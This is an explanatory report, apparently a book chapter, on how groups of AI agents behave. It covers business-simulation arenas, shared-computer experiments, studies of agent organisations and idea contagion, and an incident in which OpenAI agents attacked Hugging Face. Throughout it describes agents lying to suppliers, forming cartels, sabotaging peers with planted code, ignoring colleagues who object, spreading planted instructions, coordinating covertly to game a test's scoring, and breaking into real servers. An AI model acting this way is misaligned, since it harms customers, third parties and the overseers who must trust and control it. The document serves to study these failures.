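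GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model that Andon Labs had seen lie to suppliers. It also kept goods it had not been charged for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. xAI's Grok 4.7 recorded a policy of concealing duplicate shipments in its notes, so a single dishonest decision could guide its behavior for the rest of the year.

The evidence that collusion ended comes from only a few games. A model that colluded in half of its games would still play four games without colluding about 6% of the time. The thirty refusals by Opus 5.5 are stronger evidence, but refusals within one game are not independent, because an agent that has written down a decision tends to repeat it. The choice of rivals may also have affected the result, since Opus 4.8 accepted invitations from Fable 5, while Opus 5.5 did not play against Fable 5 or Opus 5.

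### The training that Anthropic removed

The change between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 is the most informative part of this history because the developer has explained it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8, its safety and capability report on the model, states that Opus 4.7 had training "focused on business skills and robustness against adversarial agents". Anthropic found that this training "inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior including dishonesty" and removed it for Opus 4.8. According to the card, Opus 4.8 did not show the same misconduct in Vending-Bench, but it did worse in business because it fell for scams more easily and negotiated less well with other agents. Anthropic was then working on training to improve business skills while keeping the model's behaviour ethical.

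Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 sent fraudulent wholesalers about thirty times as much money as Opus 4.7 had. In one run, Opus 4.8 paid over $9,000 for a supplier's "membership". Opus 4.7 had bargained suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted.

Not all of the lost profit came from gullibility. Anthropic published balances at two levels of reasoning effort:

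| | High effort | Maximum effort |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | $7,971 | $10,937 |
| Opus 4.8 | $5,787 | $2,992 |

Opus 4.8 earned 27% less than Opus 4.7 at high effort and 73% less at maximum effort, because the extra reasoning raised Opus 4.7's earnings and lowered Opus 4.8's. Andon Labs suggests that Opus 4.8 had a memory problem. At maximum effort, it produced about five times as much reasoning text as Opus 4.7, which filled its context window and made the software condense its history more than twice as often. It also rewrote the same strategy document about 100 times per run, often left its machine mostly empty and overpriced its drinks. None of these faults is obviously connected to honesty or scams, so the gap at high effort is a better guide to how much the removed training had added to earnings, though that gap may have other causes too.

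Removing the training may also have had effects outside business. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, strongly suspects that it made the model more vulnerable to prompt injection, in which hostile instructions hidden in a web page or file take control of an agent. On one measure he quotes, attacks succeeded 0.26% of the time against Opus 4.8, up from 0.07% against Opus 4.7. He argues that honesty has a serious drawback if it depends on nobody teaching the model how others cheat. However, a general loss of wariness should have affected both computer use and browser use. Opus 4.8 did much worse than its predecessor when operating a computer, but browser use showed a different pattern, which Mowshowitz had not expected.

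### Did the misconduct disappear?

Anderson writes that lies, illegal cartels, threats to rivals and unpaid refunds "disappeared" once Anthropic removed the training. But Andon Labs, which ran the tests, found that Opus 4.8 still fixed prices and divided markets with rivals, though less often than earlier models. In one game, Opus 4.8 considered whether agreeing on prices was collusion that someone might report, decided that the simulation allowed it, and raised its prices for core drinks by about 34%. It later wrote that "the collusion held perfectly". It also frequently threatened to start a price war with agents that departed from the agreed price.

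Anthropic's wording may have caused the confusion. The system card reports that Andon Labs found no clear instances of the concerning conduct seen in earlier models, but that passage is about Vending-Bench 2, a single-player test in which an agent has no rivals to collude with. Lies to suppliers and about refunds disappeared from Andon Labs' runs, but collusion only became less common.

Anderson also writes that Claude began this conduct when Anthropic introduced the training. The system card does not establish this, because it names Opus 4.7 only as an example and does not state whether Opus 4.6, which had already formed a cartel and lied to suppliers, had the same training.

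### What the comparison can show

Opus 4.8's training differed from Opus 4.7's in more than one way. Opus 4.8 reported flawed code far more honestly than any earlier Claude model, so other changes may have made it more honest in general, including in the arena. Anthropic says it investigates how particular training environments affect alignment, so its claim that the business training "contributed" to dishonesty presumably rests on internal comparisons. The system card does not include those comparisons, so outsiders can do little to check the causal claim.

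The removed training also combined business rewards with practice against cheats, which might have different effects. The business rewards may have taught the model to lie, much as training for profit made the bargaining agents described earlier less honest, while practice against cheats might teach only suspicion. If only the business rewards caused the dishonesty, Anthropic could have kept the practice against cheats and avoided most of the losses to scammers. But learning to recognise tricks may also have taught the model to use them. The system card treats the two as one component, so the comparison cannot show whether the practice contributed to the dishonesty.

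The small number of runs adds to the uncertainty. Andon Labs also ran Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 in other business simulations, where Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally prone to collude, chance would still produce a gap at least that wide about one time in ten. Part of the difference may also come from sociability, because Fable 5 sent about six times as many emails to other agents. Sociability does not explain all of it, however, since Fable 5 tried to coordinate with rivals more than twice as often per email as Opus 4.8 did.

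A much better experiment would train two copies of a model that differ only in the disputed component, or in one half of it, and have each play dozens of arena games against the same rivals. Only a developer could do this at the scale of Opus 4.7, but academic groups could try it with small models like those in the bargaining experiments.

The instructions also limit the conclusions. They make the bank balance the only measure of success, and the management ignores every complaint, so the arena shows what an agent will do when its principal rewards profit alone and nobody enforces any rules. Some companies will deploy agents in roughly those conditions. But the arena does not show what the same agent would do if told to obey competition law and never to deceive a supplier. TechRepublic cites another test, the Manager Coercion Benchmark, in which a clear instruction not to coerce reduced the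 worst conduct in every model tested. Running each arena game with and without such a rule would show how much of the misconduct an instruction can prevent.

### Agents that recognise the test

Opus 4.8 often identified its environment as a simulation, which could make it behave better or worse. A cartel can seem harmless if no real person gets hurt. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment to customers because they were "part of the simulation anyway". In other cases, Opus 4.8 turned down collusion because it was "probably against the rules" and might bring a penalty. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, had refused on the grounds that ethics mattered more than short-term gains. A model that behaves well only for fear of being caught may not do so in a real market where detection is unlikely.

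Anthropic has some evidence that awareness of being tested has little effect on how a model behaves. When its researchers suppressed Opus 4.8's internal representations of being tested, the model's behaviour changed only modestly. But they did this in their own tests, not in the arena. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that Anthropic underestimates how often the model recognises a test, partly because monitoring the model's text misses any reasoning it doesn't write out.

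The problem has since become more obvious. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news article from November, Claude Fable 5.2 recognized Vending-Bench 2 and remembered details from the published paper, such as the price sensitivity assigned to each product. It treated a supplier's closure as a possible trap and customers' complaints as test questions. It bargained weakly and missed wholesale discounts by placing only small orders. It came twelfth, although it is one of the strongest models available.

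With real trade, the excuse that nobody gets hurt would no longer apply. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models devise their own businesses and compete for profit from actual customers. The early businesses include Santa Picked Up, which made four sales and lost $177, and Same Day Funeral Programs, which made two sales and lost $503. Businesses this small have few opportunities to form a cartel.

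### Whether resisting cheats requires cheating

The two Opus models suggest a trade-off, in which an agent that can hold its own against dishonest partners becomes dishonest itself. Part of that trade-off is real, because an agent that stops lying loses the discounts that lies can win. Opus 5.5, for example, used a false quote to get a lower price on sodas. Some of the bargaining skill that Opus 4.8 lost may therefore have been a willingness to lie.

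Avoiding fraud is different, because checking a wholesaler before sending it money requires no deception. The results from OpenAI's models also show that high earnings do not depend on misconduct. GPT-6 Astra had the highest balance of any model in the table, and Andon Labs never caught it lying. In the July arena, GPT-5.6 Sol finished with about $7,400 and Opus 5 with about $7,000, although GPT-5.6 Sol paid customers $655 in refunds across the games and Opus 5 paid $8.54. GPT-5.6 Sol's refunds averaged about $109 in each of the six games, or 1.5% of its final balance. The comparison shows that an agent can do well in this test without lying to suppliers, but it cannot show how OpenAI achieved this, because these models differ from Claude in far more than their training for business.

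Fable 5.2 and Opus 4.8 failed in opposite ways. One trusted suppliers it should have checked, and the other distrusted so many that it missed good deals. Developers want an agent that can tell trustworthy suppliers from untrustworthy ones, but rewards based only on profit teach that skill together with every profitable form of dishonesty. Anthropic's later releases show how hard it is to get the skill without the dishonesty. Opus 5 recovered the earnings that Opus 4.8 had lost, but it also went back to forming cartels and lying. Opus 5.5 stopped forming cartels, but it earned less and still lied to suppliers.

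## Agents sharing computers, code and information

The agents in Vending-Bench Arena could deceive and undercut each other, but each ran its own business. Agents that share a computer can also overwrite each other's files, use up the computer's capacity or shut each other down. In August 2026, Anthropic published a series of experiments on such situations. Most used groups of agents built on the same Claude model, so agents in a group differed only in their instructions and in what they had seen.

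### Three agents and one program

Anthropic ran the conflict experiment after seeing something similar in a real deployment. Three copies of one model, each working from its own virtual machine, had to rewrite the same Python program on a shared computer, each in a different language, such as Rust, Go or TypeScript. Anthropic didn't tell the copies about each other and gave them four hours. It ran the experiment 120 times for each model.

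None of the three instructions was hostile, but when their work was overwritten, agents built on every model quickly assumed that someone was obstructing them on purpose. Instead of asking who else was working on the program and why, they began to sabotage the others while protecting their own work. They disabled each other's accounts, ran scripts that kept shutting down competing programs, and planted malicious code, some of it self-replicating, disguised as another agent's.

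The researchers sorted the results into four groups. A run ended by force if one agent locked the others out, usually by removing their access rights. It ended in passivity if all but one agent refused to continue, and in a truce if all three agreed on a way to settle the matter. The remaining runs were unsettled after four hours. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. With Mythos 5, 98% of the 120 runs ended in a truce.

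In many of the truces, the agents removed their malicious code, explained the conflict in written notes and asked a human to step in. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote, "My peers have behaved with integrity. I behaved badly with the cloaked daemon." Giving way also stops the damage, but it lets the most stubborn agent prevail, so agents that always give way are as easy to exploit here as the unconditional cooperators were in Trust-and-Split.

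The 98% figure reflects only how the runs ended. In some runs with Mythos 5 and its predecessor Mythos Preview, one agent locked the others out and later restored their access. Such a run counts as a truce, but a company whose program was unavailable during the lockout would still have been harmed. Anthropic concludes that more capable models are not necessarily better coordinated and can use force sooner. It attributes the worst escalation, by Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, to a failure to consider what the other agents were trying to do. Newer models also have different alignment training, so it is unclear from the comparison how much of the improvement came from capability.

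In several runs, Mythos 5 agents settled the matter by agreeing to measure how well the program performed in each language and keep the version that did best. The Rust agent noted in its reasoning that Rust would probably win such a test, and called its proposal "self-serving but genuinely principled". It also looked for measures that would favour Rust but seem neutral to the others, so as "not to be seen as metric shopping". The Go and TypeScript agents lost, conceded gracefully and stopped following their users' instructions.

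The contest did much less damage than sabotage would have, but the agents had no authority to stake their users' instructions on it. Suppose one user had asked for TypeScript because the company's programmers know it. Speed would matter little to that user, so the agents would have decided the question by a measure that suited somebody else. The contest also comes close to the definition of collusion, even though it ended a conflict, because none of the principals had approved it. Anderson describes the general difficulty that developers want agents to keep to their assigned goals when a group has other goals, but not so eagerly that they take extreme action. The agents here could have avoided both faults by proposing the contest to their users before holding it.

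### Identical choices and scarce resources

In another experiment, agents managed jobs for a system with limited capacity. When they had no other way to coordinate, they wrote programs that requested a place in the queue 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs, about one for every 20,000 requests.

Agents that share a computer system can face a social dilemma over how often to send requests. Suppose ten agents each send one request a second, and the system chooses at random which requests to serve. On average, each agent gets a tenth of the served requests. If one agent sends 30 requests a second instead, it gets 30 out of every 39, or 77%. If all ten do this, each gets a tenth again, but the system has 30 times as many requests to handle.

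Computer networks have long dealt with a similar problem by making each sender wait for a random time after a failed attempt to send. This works even if all the senders run the same program, because their different waits make them retry at different times. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents can agree on rules, but adds that whether this works would depend on the agents' instructions and on how readily the model collaborates.

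Copies of a model also make the same choices when nothing is scarce. When 30 agents started building a game at the same time, 18 gave their separate versions of the code the same name. In another run, each agent in a group was told to create something impressive, and more than half built either a ray tracer, which computes realistic images, or a compiler that can translate its own code. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, although they could have warned each other.

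Similarity helps when agents only need to match, as with driving on the same side of the road. It causes trouble when they need to divide up work or take turns. It also did not help agents cooperate in an iterated prisoner's dilemma with communication, where they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same moment, sharply reducing their rewards. With the payoffs used earlier, each would fall from 3 points a round to 1. An agent that expected the others to choose as it did would have seen that it could get only 3 or 1, and would have kept cooperating.

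Agents can also waste resources by talking. In February 2026, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues gave six agents email accounts, a chat server, lasting memory and control of their own virtual machines for the study *Agents of Chaos*. Twenty researchers then spent two weeks trying to make the agents fail. This method can show that a failure is possible, but not how often it would occur.

One researcher told two of the agents, Ash and Flux, to answer each other's messages and always add a question. They continued for about an hour, designing a coordination protocol that nobody had requested, and then stopped on their own. In another test, Flux mistook its own earlier messages in a shared channel for those of a second copy of itself and began posting its source code publicly so that the two could compare. Ash correctly diagnosed the confusion but did nothing about it, and Flux took about six minutes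 to work it out. A test of one agent would not have revealed this fault, because it arose from how the channel labelled messages.

### Working on the same code

Programmers propose a change to shared code by opening a pull request, and the change takes effect when someone merges it into the main version. The more contributors work on the code, the more their changes can clash, because any two contributors can make conflicting changes. Ten agents form 45 pairs, while 80 form 3,160.

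Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents build a text-based fantasy game in 12 hours. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and they shared a forum and a code repository. Agents merged a smaller proportion of their pull requests as the groups grew, and the drop was steep for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. In groups of 80, these models opened 876 and 980 pull requests but closed few of them. The changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them.

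Newer models merged most of their work. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents did this largely by working separately, with the typical agent writing almost everything in its own files. This is a reasonable way to avoid conflicts, and human teams do it too, but it works only if the project can be split into independent parts. Sonnet 5 was the only model to combine a high merge rate with relatively more shared files, though every model shared few files.

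Assigning roles or appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference. All the games were bad because they did not run at a speed people could play at and their interfaces were incomprehensible. A high merge rate therefore shows that agents can fit their work together, but the result may still be useless.

Searching for security flaws is easier to divide, because one agent's failure to find a flaw does not spoil another's work. In a separate experiment, 45 agents searched 15 open-source projects, discussed their findings on a forum and reviewed each other's work. The researchers compared them with agents that worked alone on assigned parts of the code. With Mythos Preview, the results were:

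| | Agents working alone | Coordinated group |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | 21 | 266 |
| Text processed and generated (million tokens) | 6.5 | 27 |
| Flaws per million tokens | 3.2 | 9.9 |

About half of the flaws the group found were outside the parts of the code that the solitary agents were told to search. Excluding those, the group found roughly 5 flaws per million tokens, which Anthropic considers comparable to the solitary agents' rate. Much of the group's advantage therefore came from choosing where to look. Its members also built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaws. The two methods found only 12 flaws in common, so running both would find more than either alone.

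Joint work has improved since those tests. The 1,000 agents that reproduced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem used an early version of Fable 5.2, which shares its underlying model with Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Martin reports that these agents used general tools, whereas an earlier proof by dozens of agents relied on a system called Prove2Me. However, a proof suits a large team especially well because a computer can check each part as soon as an agent submits it. No such check exists for whether a game is enjoyable.

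### Whom to believe

Agents that share information have to decide what to trust. In one of Anthropic's tests, a listening agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, about a world it could not observe. Four scripted sources each reported on part of that world, and one lied at a fixed rate about facts that affected the decision. The reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict what honest sources reported. Nobody told the listener that a source might be unreliable.

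As the lies became more frequent, accuracy in choosing routes fell to 62% for the Sonnet models but stayed near 85% for Mythos 5. Newer models generally came closer to the score of an ideal listener that discounts the liar. However, the test used a simple liar that lied at the same rate throughout. A rival with something to gain could tell the truth until other agents trusted it, then lie once when the stakes were highest.

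Another test required agents to believe facts that only one of them reported. Groups of four agents chose between two options, in decisions such as hiring or buying property. The facts that all four knew favoured the worse option, and each agent also knew something the others didn't. For example, suppose all four know two advantages of candidate A, and each knows a different advantage of candidate B. Each agent sees two points for A and one for B, but if they pool what they know, B leads by four to two.

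Across 400 runs per model, a majority of agents chose the better option about 85% of the time in Mythos 5 groups and 17% to 36% of the time in groups built on the other models. If four agents each voted at random, at least three would pick the better option 31% of the time, so most models' groups did no better after discussion than they would have by guessing. A single agent that had all the facts was right nearly every time. Dividing the information among four agents therefore lowered even the best model's accuracy by about 15 percentage points.

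Anthropic points out that an agent that became more sceptical of everyone would do better in the test with the liar, but would also ignore the colleague with the decisive fact in the other test. Mythos 5 did best on both, which suggests that it was better at weighing evidence rather than simply more or less trusting. But all four agents in the group test were trying to find the right answer, whereas agents with rival principals would have reasons to withhold or invent facts.

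Agreement between agents can also create false confidence. Shapira and colleagues describe two agents built on Claude Opus 4.6, Doug and Mira, that received an email from a researcher posing as their owner. The email warned that an impostor had taken over the owner's chat account. Both agents correctly rejected it as a trick, and Mira praised the "good redundancy" of having two of them notice. But their agreement added almost nothing to the evidence, because they had checked by asking that same chat account, and an impostor would have given the same reassuring answer.

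The same two agents also showed that one agent can make another more careful. A researcher asked both to move a file, and Doug refused while Mira complied. When the agents discussed the request, Doug warned that the researcher was using the same approach on both of them, and Mira said it would refuse in future. The investigators found no lasting record of this decision in Mira's memory files, so it may not have lasted beyond the conversation.

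### Organisations that work around objections

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, tested whether teams of agents follow the rules that their members follow when working alone. They built a simulated consulting firm and a simulated software team, and gave the same tasks to a single agent using the same model.

The ten consulting tasks came from real cases in which US federal agencies had punished companies. One was to plan how a regional bank could increase its market presence and profits, a goal that a real lender had pursued through discrimination. Another model graded the proposals for business value and for how well they followed the published principles used to train Claude. In the two software tasks, profit conflicted measurably with avoiding harm. In one, the team built a news recommender, and false articles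 tended to attract more views. In the other, the team decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and treating a patient cost eight times as much as sending one home.

With Claude Opus 4.1, organisations scored higher than single agents on business goals and lower on ethics. On the consulting tasks, the ethics gap was 2.92 points on a scale from 1 to 7. Single agents refused more often, and a refusal received a top ethics score, but the gap was still 2.27 points when refusals were excluded. Human raters also judged the organisations' proposals less ethical in a sample of 74 proposals.

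The records suggest two causes. First, managers divided the work into narrow tasks, and ethical concerns they did not write into a task tended to disappear. An agent that only searched the web or projected profits did not consider whom the plan might hurt, whereas an agent working alone saw the whole problem. Second, when other agents objected by email, their colleagues ignored the objections and then stopped writing to those agents.

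Refusal is a much weaker safeguard when agents work around those that refuse. If each agent independently refuses a task half the time, a group of four will contain at least one willing agent 94% of the time. If the others send their work to a willing agent, the project nearly always goes ahead.

Reviewers did not reliably help. In one run, an agent wrote a strategy that maximised false news and asked a colleague to approve it. The colleague had developed a more balanced method but approved the proposal without mentioning the difference. Shen and colleagues found that simple review steps did not close the gap. They also found similar results across 90 sampled designs for the organisation, which had between 3 and 16 agents and various hierarchies.

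A newer model made more difference. The table gives the organisation's ethics score minus the single agent's, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Task | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consulting | −0.483 | −0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | −0.154 | −0.007 |
| News recommendations | −0.142 | −0.142 |

The amount by which the team did worse than the single agent shrank to almost nothing in two settings but did not change in the third, news recommendations. In that setting, Opus 4.5 recommended less misinformation than Opus 4.1 both alone and in a team, so a developer that tested only the single agent would have seen progress without knowing that the gap remained.

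The researchers found no general gap in ethics between single agents and organisations for OpenAI's models, but these comparisons are weak. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even when working alone, so its score had little room to fall in organisations. GPT-5-mini had trouble sending emails in the right format, and its organisations were much less effective than single agents. The study shows that a model that behaves well alone can behave worse in a team, but not that this will happen with every model or task.

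### Ideas that pass from agent to agent

In these organisations, misconduct arose from how the agents divided their work, but it could also spread by persuasion. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied ideas that lead an agent to pass them on. They put six agents on a shared coding project and gave one of them a prompt containing an ideology and an urge to spread it. That agent could only send messages. Because nobody could predict which wording would spread, another model repeatedly rewrote the prompts, and the researchers kept the most successful versions. They counted an agent as infected if its memory file clearly promoted the idea at the end.

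Harmless ideas spread more easily than harmful ones. In one run, agents built on Claude Haiku 4.5 adopted whale welfare as a cause, wrote code to translate whale calls and planned to contact whale researchers. The idea that AI should dominate humans spread among agents built on Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and a Qwen model, but not among those built on Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Gemini agents that held this idea often discussed converting or excluding the rest of the team. They rarely took more serious actions, but in one of 20 trials they probed the cloud system that hosted them.

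To see how far an idea could travel, the researchers also let agents meet in pairs and erased each agent's conversation after the meeting. The idea then survived only in files. This time it included an instruction, such as to save an advertisement or run an unknown script. Where the new host stored it made a large difference:

| Where the agent stored the idea | Share of infected agents | Chance of infecting the next agent |
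|---|---|---|
| The file that the software adds to every prompt | 88% | 55% |
| Another file | 12% | 17% |

An idea keeps spreading if each infected agent passes it to more than one other on average. The average chance of infection is about 50%, so each infected agent would have to meet more than two new agents. Agents that stored the idea in an ordinary file usually failed to mention it at their next meeting. A developer could therefore slow the spread considerably by not letting agents edit their own standing instructions.

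Ideas also changed as they spread, unless agents copied them word for word. A claim that agents owed their existence to American technology turned into a remark about their dependence on Linux, the operating system they ran on. Such an idea may still spread after it has lost its original purpose.

General capability did not predict resistance well. GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible to the ideas with instructions as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, while Sonnet 4.6 was immune. The researchers mostly refined their wording against Haiku and Gemini 3 Flash, so some other models may look more resistant than they would against an attacker who targeted them. The lack of targeting does not explain Sonnet's result, because attempts to develop instructions against it failed even when the instructions were harmless.

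A short warning about self-spreading ideas made agents almost completely immune to them, and warned agents sometimes persuaded infected ones to remove the idea from their files. The same method of developing ideas failed on a simulated social network, where agents were more suspicious and other posts diluted the message. Papadopoulos and colleagues also examined Moltbook, a real social network for agents, and found several attempts to spread such ideas but no evidence that any had spread very successfully. They consider the threat real but limited for now. The agents in their experiments often had little else to do, which made infection easier, but they also had little time to act on an idea.

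A warning is harder to apply if the messages contain nothing suspicious. *Thought Virus* (Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues, 2026) used numbers that a model associates with an unrelated word. The researchers tried every three-digit number on a small Qwen model and found, for example, that telling it to love the number 613 made it more likely to name the lion as its favourite animal. They then told the first of six agents in a chain to love the number and share its enthusiasm for it. They discarded the few conversations that mentioned the animal.

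The bias reached the end of the chain but weakened along the way. With the average lion number, the first agent named the lion 20 times as often as it did with random numbers, while the sixth agent named it about twice as often. In the sixth agent, the effect was statistically clear for only three of the ten animals tested.

The effect on truthfulness was much smaller. The researchers chose some numbers that made the model more accurate on questions about common misconceptions and others that made it less accurate. In a chain of three agents, the average difference in accuracy between the two kinds of number was 1.0, 0.6 and 0.4 percentage points. Talking about either kind lowered accuracy by 4.5 to 8 points from the model's normal 78.7%, so the distraction reduced accuracy far more than the hidden bias did. A later conference listing of *Thought Virus* replaced "viral misalignment" in the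 subtitle with "spreading subliminal biases", which fits these results better.

How far a bias spreads also depends on which agent has it. *Corrupting Ties* (2026) describes a network in which a central agent communicated with four others. When the researchers biased the central agent, about 27% of the other agents' decisions changed. Biasing one, two or three of the outer agents had almost no effect on the central agent's final decision. An agent that coordinates a team therefore deserves more protection than the agents that report to it.

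*Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (2026) finds that removing a belief from a group is harder than keeping it out. Repeating the agents' original instructions may not help. *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026) finds that ordinary agents drifted towards antisocial behaviour in social dilemma games, and that repeating their system prompt often made the drift worse. Reminding them of their existing character traits worked better.

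Agents that share information can spread security risks as well as useful skills. Shapira and colleagues saw one agent, Doug, teach another, Mira, how to download research papers, and the two worked out together why the first method failed on Mira's machine. A third agent, Ash, had agreed to follow a "constitution" that an outsider could edit. The outsider planted instructions in it, and Ash followed them about half the time. Ash also sent the link to another agent without being asked, which gave the outsider a possible route to that agent. Blocking all advice between agents would close this route, but it would also have stopped Doug from teaching Mira to download papers.

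### From copies to mixed populations

Most of these results come from agents that share a model. Anthropic expects agents in real use to behave less alike, because they will have different histories and presumably won't all be Claude. Identical names and simultaneous defections would then probably be less common. The result for the listener in the lying-source test should still carry over fairly well to groups of different models, because the other parties in that test were scripts.

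Using a variety of models should also slow the spread of ideas. Suppose an idea infects a susceptible agent half the time, but half of the agents an infected one meets run an immune model. The chance of infection at each meeting falls to a quarter, so an infected agent must average more than four meetings, instead of more than two, for the idea to keep spreading. Variety is a greater obstacle to hidden biases. Weckbecker and colleagues note that the link between a number and a word is specific to one model, so agents built on another model could repeat the number without picking up the bias.

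The conflict results are the hardest to extend to groups of different models. A truce requires every agent to agree, and Mythos 5 agents may have reached one so often because each was dealing with another Mythos 5. If two of them shared a computer with a Sonnet 4.6 agent, they might calm it down, or it might lock them out while they were writing a peace proposal. The Mythos 5 agents might also lock it out first, since the Mythos models were quick to lock others out. Different models could also disagree about what counts as a fair contest. Running the same experiment with models from two or three developers would be inexpensive and would resolve much of this uncertainty.

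Real populations of agents may still contain many copies of the same model. If three models had 50%, 30% and 20% of the market, two agents chosen at random would share a model 38% of the time, and agents within one company would do so more often. *Agents of Chaos* used two models, but the agents on each of its two chat servers all ran the same one, so all the interactions described here were between agents running the same model.

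## Incidents involving groups of agents

In the experiments described so far, researchers chose how many runs to make and what to compare them with, but people investigating an incident can choose neither. Finding agents doing something that nobody arranged shows that it can happen outside an experiment. Investigators usually can't tell how often it happens, because people investigate the cases that go wrong and rarely count the uneventful ones. They also struggle to establish why it happened, because they can't rerun the incident with one condition changed. The incidents of summer 2026 are still unusually informative because the agents' messages and much of their written reasoning survived.

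### A message board that nobody planned

In July 2026, several hundred OpenAI agents took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had intended each agent to work alone on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces their contact with one another to training runs two months earlier.

Some of the training tasks were impossible by mistake. On 8 May, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using online documents it could not open. While looking for a way around the block, it happened to leave a file on a shared service that agents used to install software. On 12 May, another agent needed a file it could not reach. It thought an agent elsewhere might have the file, so it left a note on the service asking for it, without much hope of an answer. The next day, other agents found such notes and began writing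 their own. OpenAI explains in its technical report that they could do this without breaking in because it had given every agent credentials for the service.

Some of OpenAI's staff saw signs of this well before the attack. One team noticed an agent using the message board in late May. On 27 June, staff responding to a security alert traced it to agents using the service as a message board, and those on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On 4 July, the volume of the agents' activity made the service unavailable. OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the messages. The leaders who handled the outage did not know about the board or understand its importance.

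### The attack on Hugging Face

The tests that resumed on 7 July included ExploitGym, in which an agent must use a known flaw in a program to retrieve a secret string. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved and some that have no solution. On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task started a new board by asking for help.

Investigators from METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what followed. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched used the board over the next five days, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board, and an unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely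 to come up as any other.

The agents tried to cheat on the test. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the secret string for any task. But they had concluded from the published description of ExploitGym that the scoring program would also check how an agent had obtained its string. They therefore looked for ways to make a cheated answer seem genuine, and targeted Hugging Face's systems as a possible source of information about the scoring program. They used previously unknown software flaws and credentials left exposed online to reach the internet and then Hugging Face's servers. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran code on 41 of those servers and copied four private code repositories.

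The agents gained nothing from this effort, because OpenAI's version of the test did not check how an agent had obtained the string. The mistake spread partly through the board. When a new agent arrived, the board's founder passed on its research and told the newcomer that the check was strict. The newcomer then coordinated much of the work on getting around the nonexistent check.

### How the agents worked together

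While it was active, this coordinator sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. METR picked 30 agents at random and found that 9 had at some point received work traceable to the coordinator. Agents specialised, handed unfinished projects to successors and agreed on words such as "HOLD" and "VETO" to stop others from interfering with a delicate step.

Some agents risked their own tasks for the group. Several agreed to crash the program they had to attack, to test whether a modified, easier version would replace it. If this didn't work, they could not get the original program back and would almost certainly fail their tasks. Those recruiting for the test looked for agents that had little working time left or that believed the scoring program would reject them anyway, and sometimes pressed them hard. One agent had reasoned, "We should obey collective," but later hesitated.

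Some players in the public goods games free-rode, but METR did not notice agents free-riding on the others' work. However, many of the volunteers thought they had already lost. An agent that expects to fail gives up little by helping, so its sacrifice is weak evidence that it would put the group ahead of a task it could still complete. A stronger case is an agent that had a very large budget left and worried about giving up its chance. Others persuaded it to go ahead, although it too suspected that its chance was already close to zero.

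The agents also coordinated poorly. One complained that others were blocking its work and ignoring its requests to pause. Another announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections, and went ahead when nobody replied in time. A third accidentally posted under another agent's name and set off an action that nobody wanted. The agents responded by adopting cryptographic signatures, which prove who wrote a message, and at least 19 of them had published keys by the end of 13 July. At least one agent appears to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

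METR found only a few cases of explicit bargaining, such as one agent offering to help keep another's file in place in return for the same help. Agents mostly shared information without asking for anything in return. They had little reason to bargain, since a general method of cheating would have helped them all.

### How much did peers matter?

Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. At the Black Hat security conference on 5 August, two OpenAI researchers showed the reasoning of an agent that had just noted this. SC Media's *Black Hat 2026* (2026) quotes the agent as continuing, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." According to Cybersecurity Dive (2026), the researchers also showed an agent that considered helping a peer, although "our task doesn't benefit", because the group might find a method everyone could use.

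Another agent stopped before running code on Hugging Face's systems, reasoning that its instructions did not cover real companies. A peer then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the agent continued, reacting excitedly to the "GO authorization". The peer had no more right than the agent to authorise the attack.

Agents could also restrain each other. One agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and invited the others to consent or veto. Another rejected the idea because it meant manipulating a real person. Some agents left after reading the board, and one called the break-in "clearly unethical". Anderson wrote in August that there was no evidence of any agent trying to report or stop the group. But OpenAI's account, published the same day, describes agents that took destructive action to stop a transfer of private data. It does not mention any agent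 alerting a person.

METR also examined the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour. An agent could give several reasons:

| Stated reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learn about the scoring program or gain access to it | 97 |
| Find a solution or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Explore whatever opportunities arose | 44 |
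| Carry out an assignment or a share of the work | 25 |
| Reset the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Help peers or the group | 21 |

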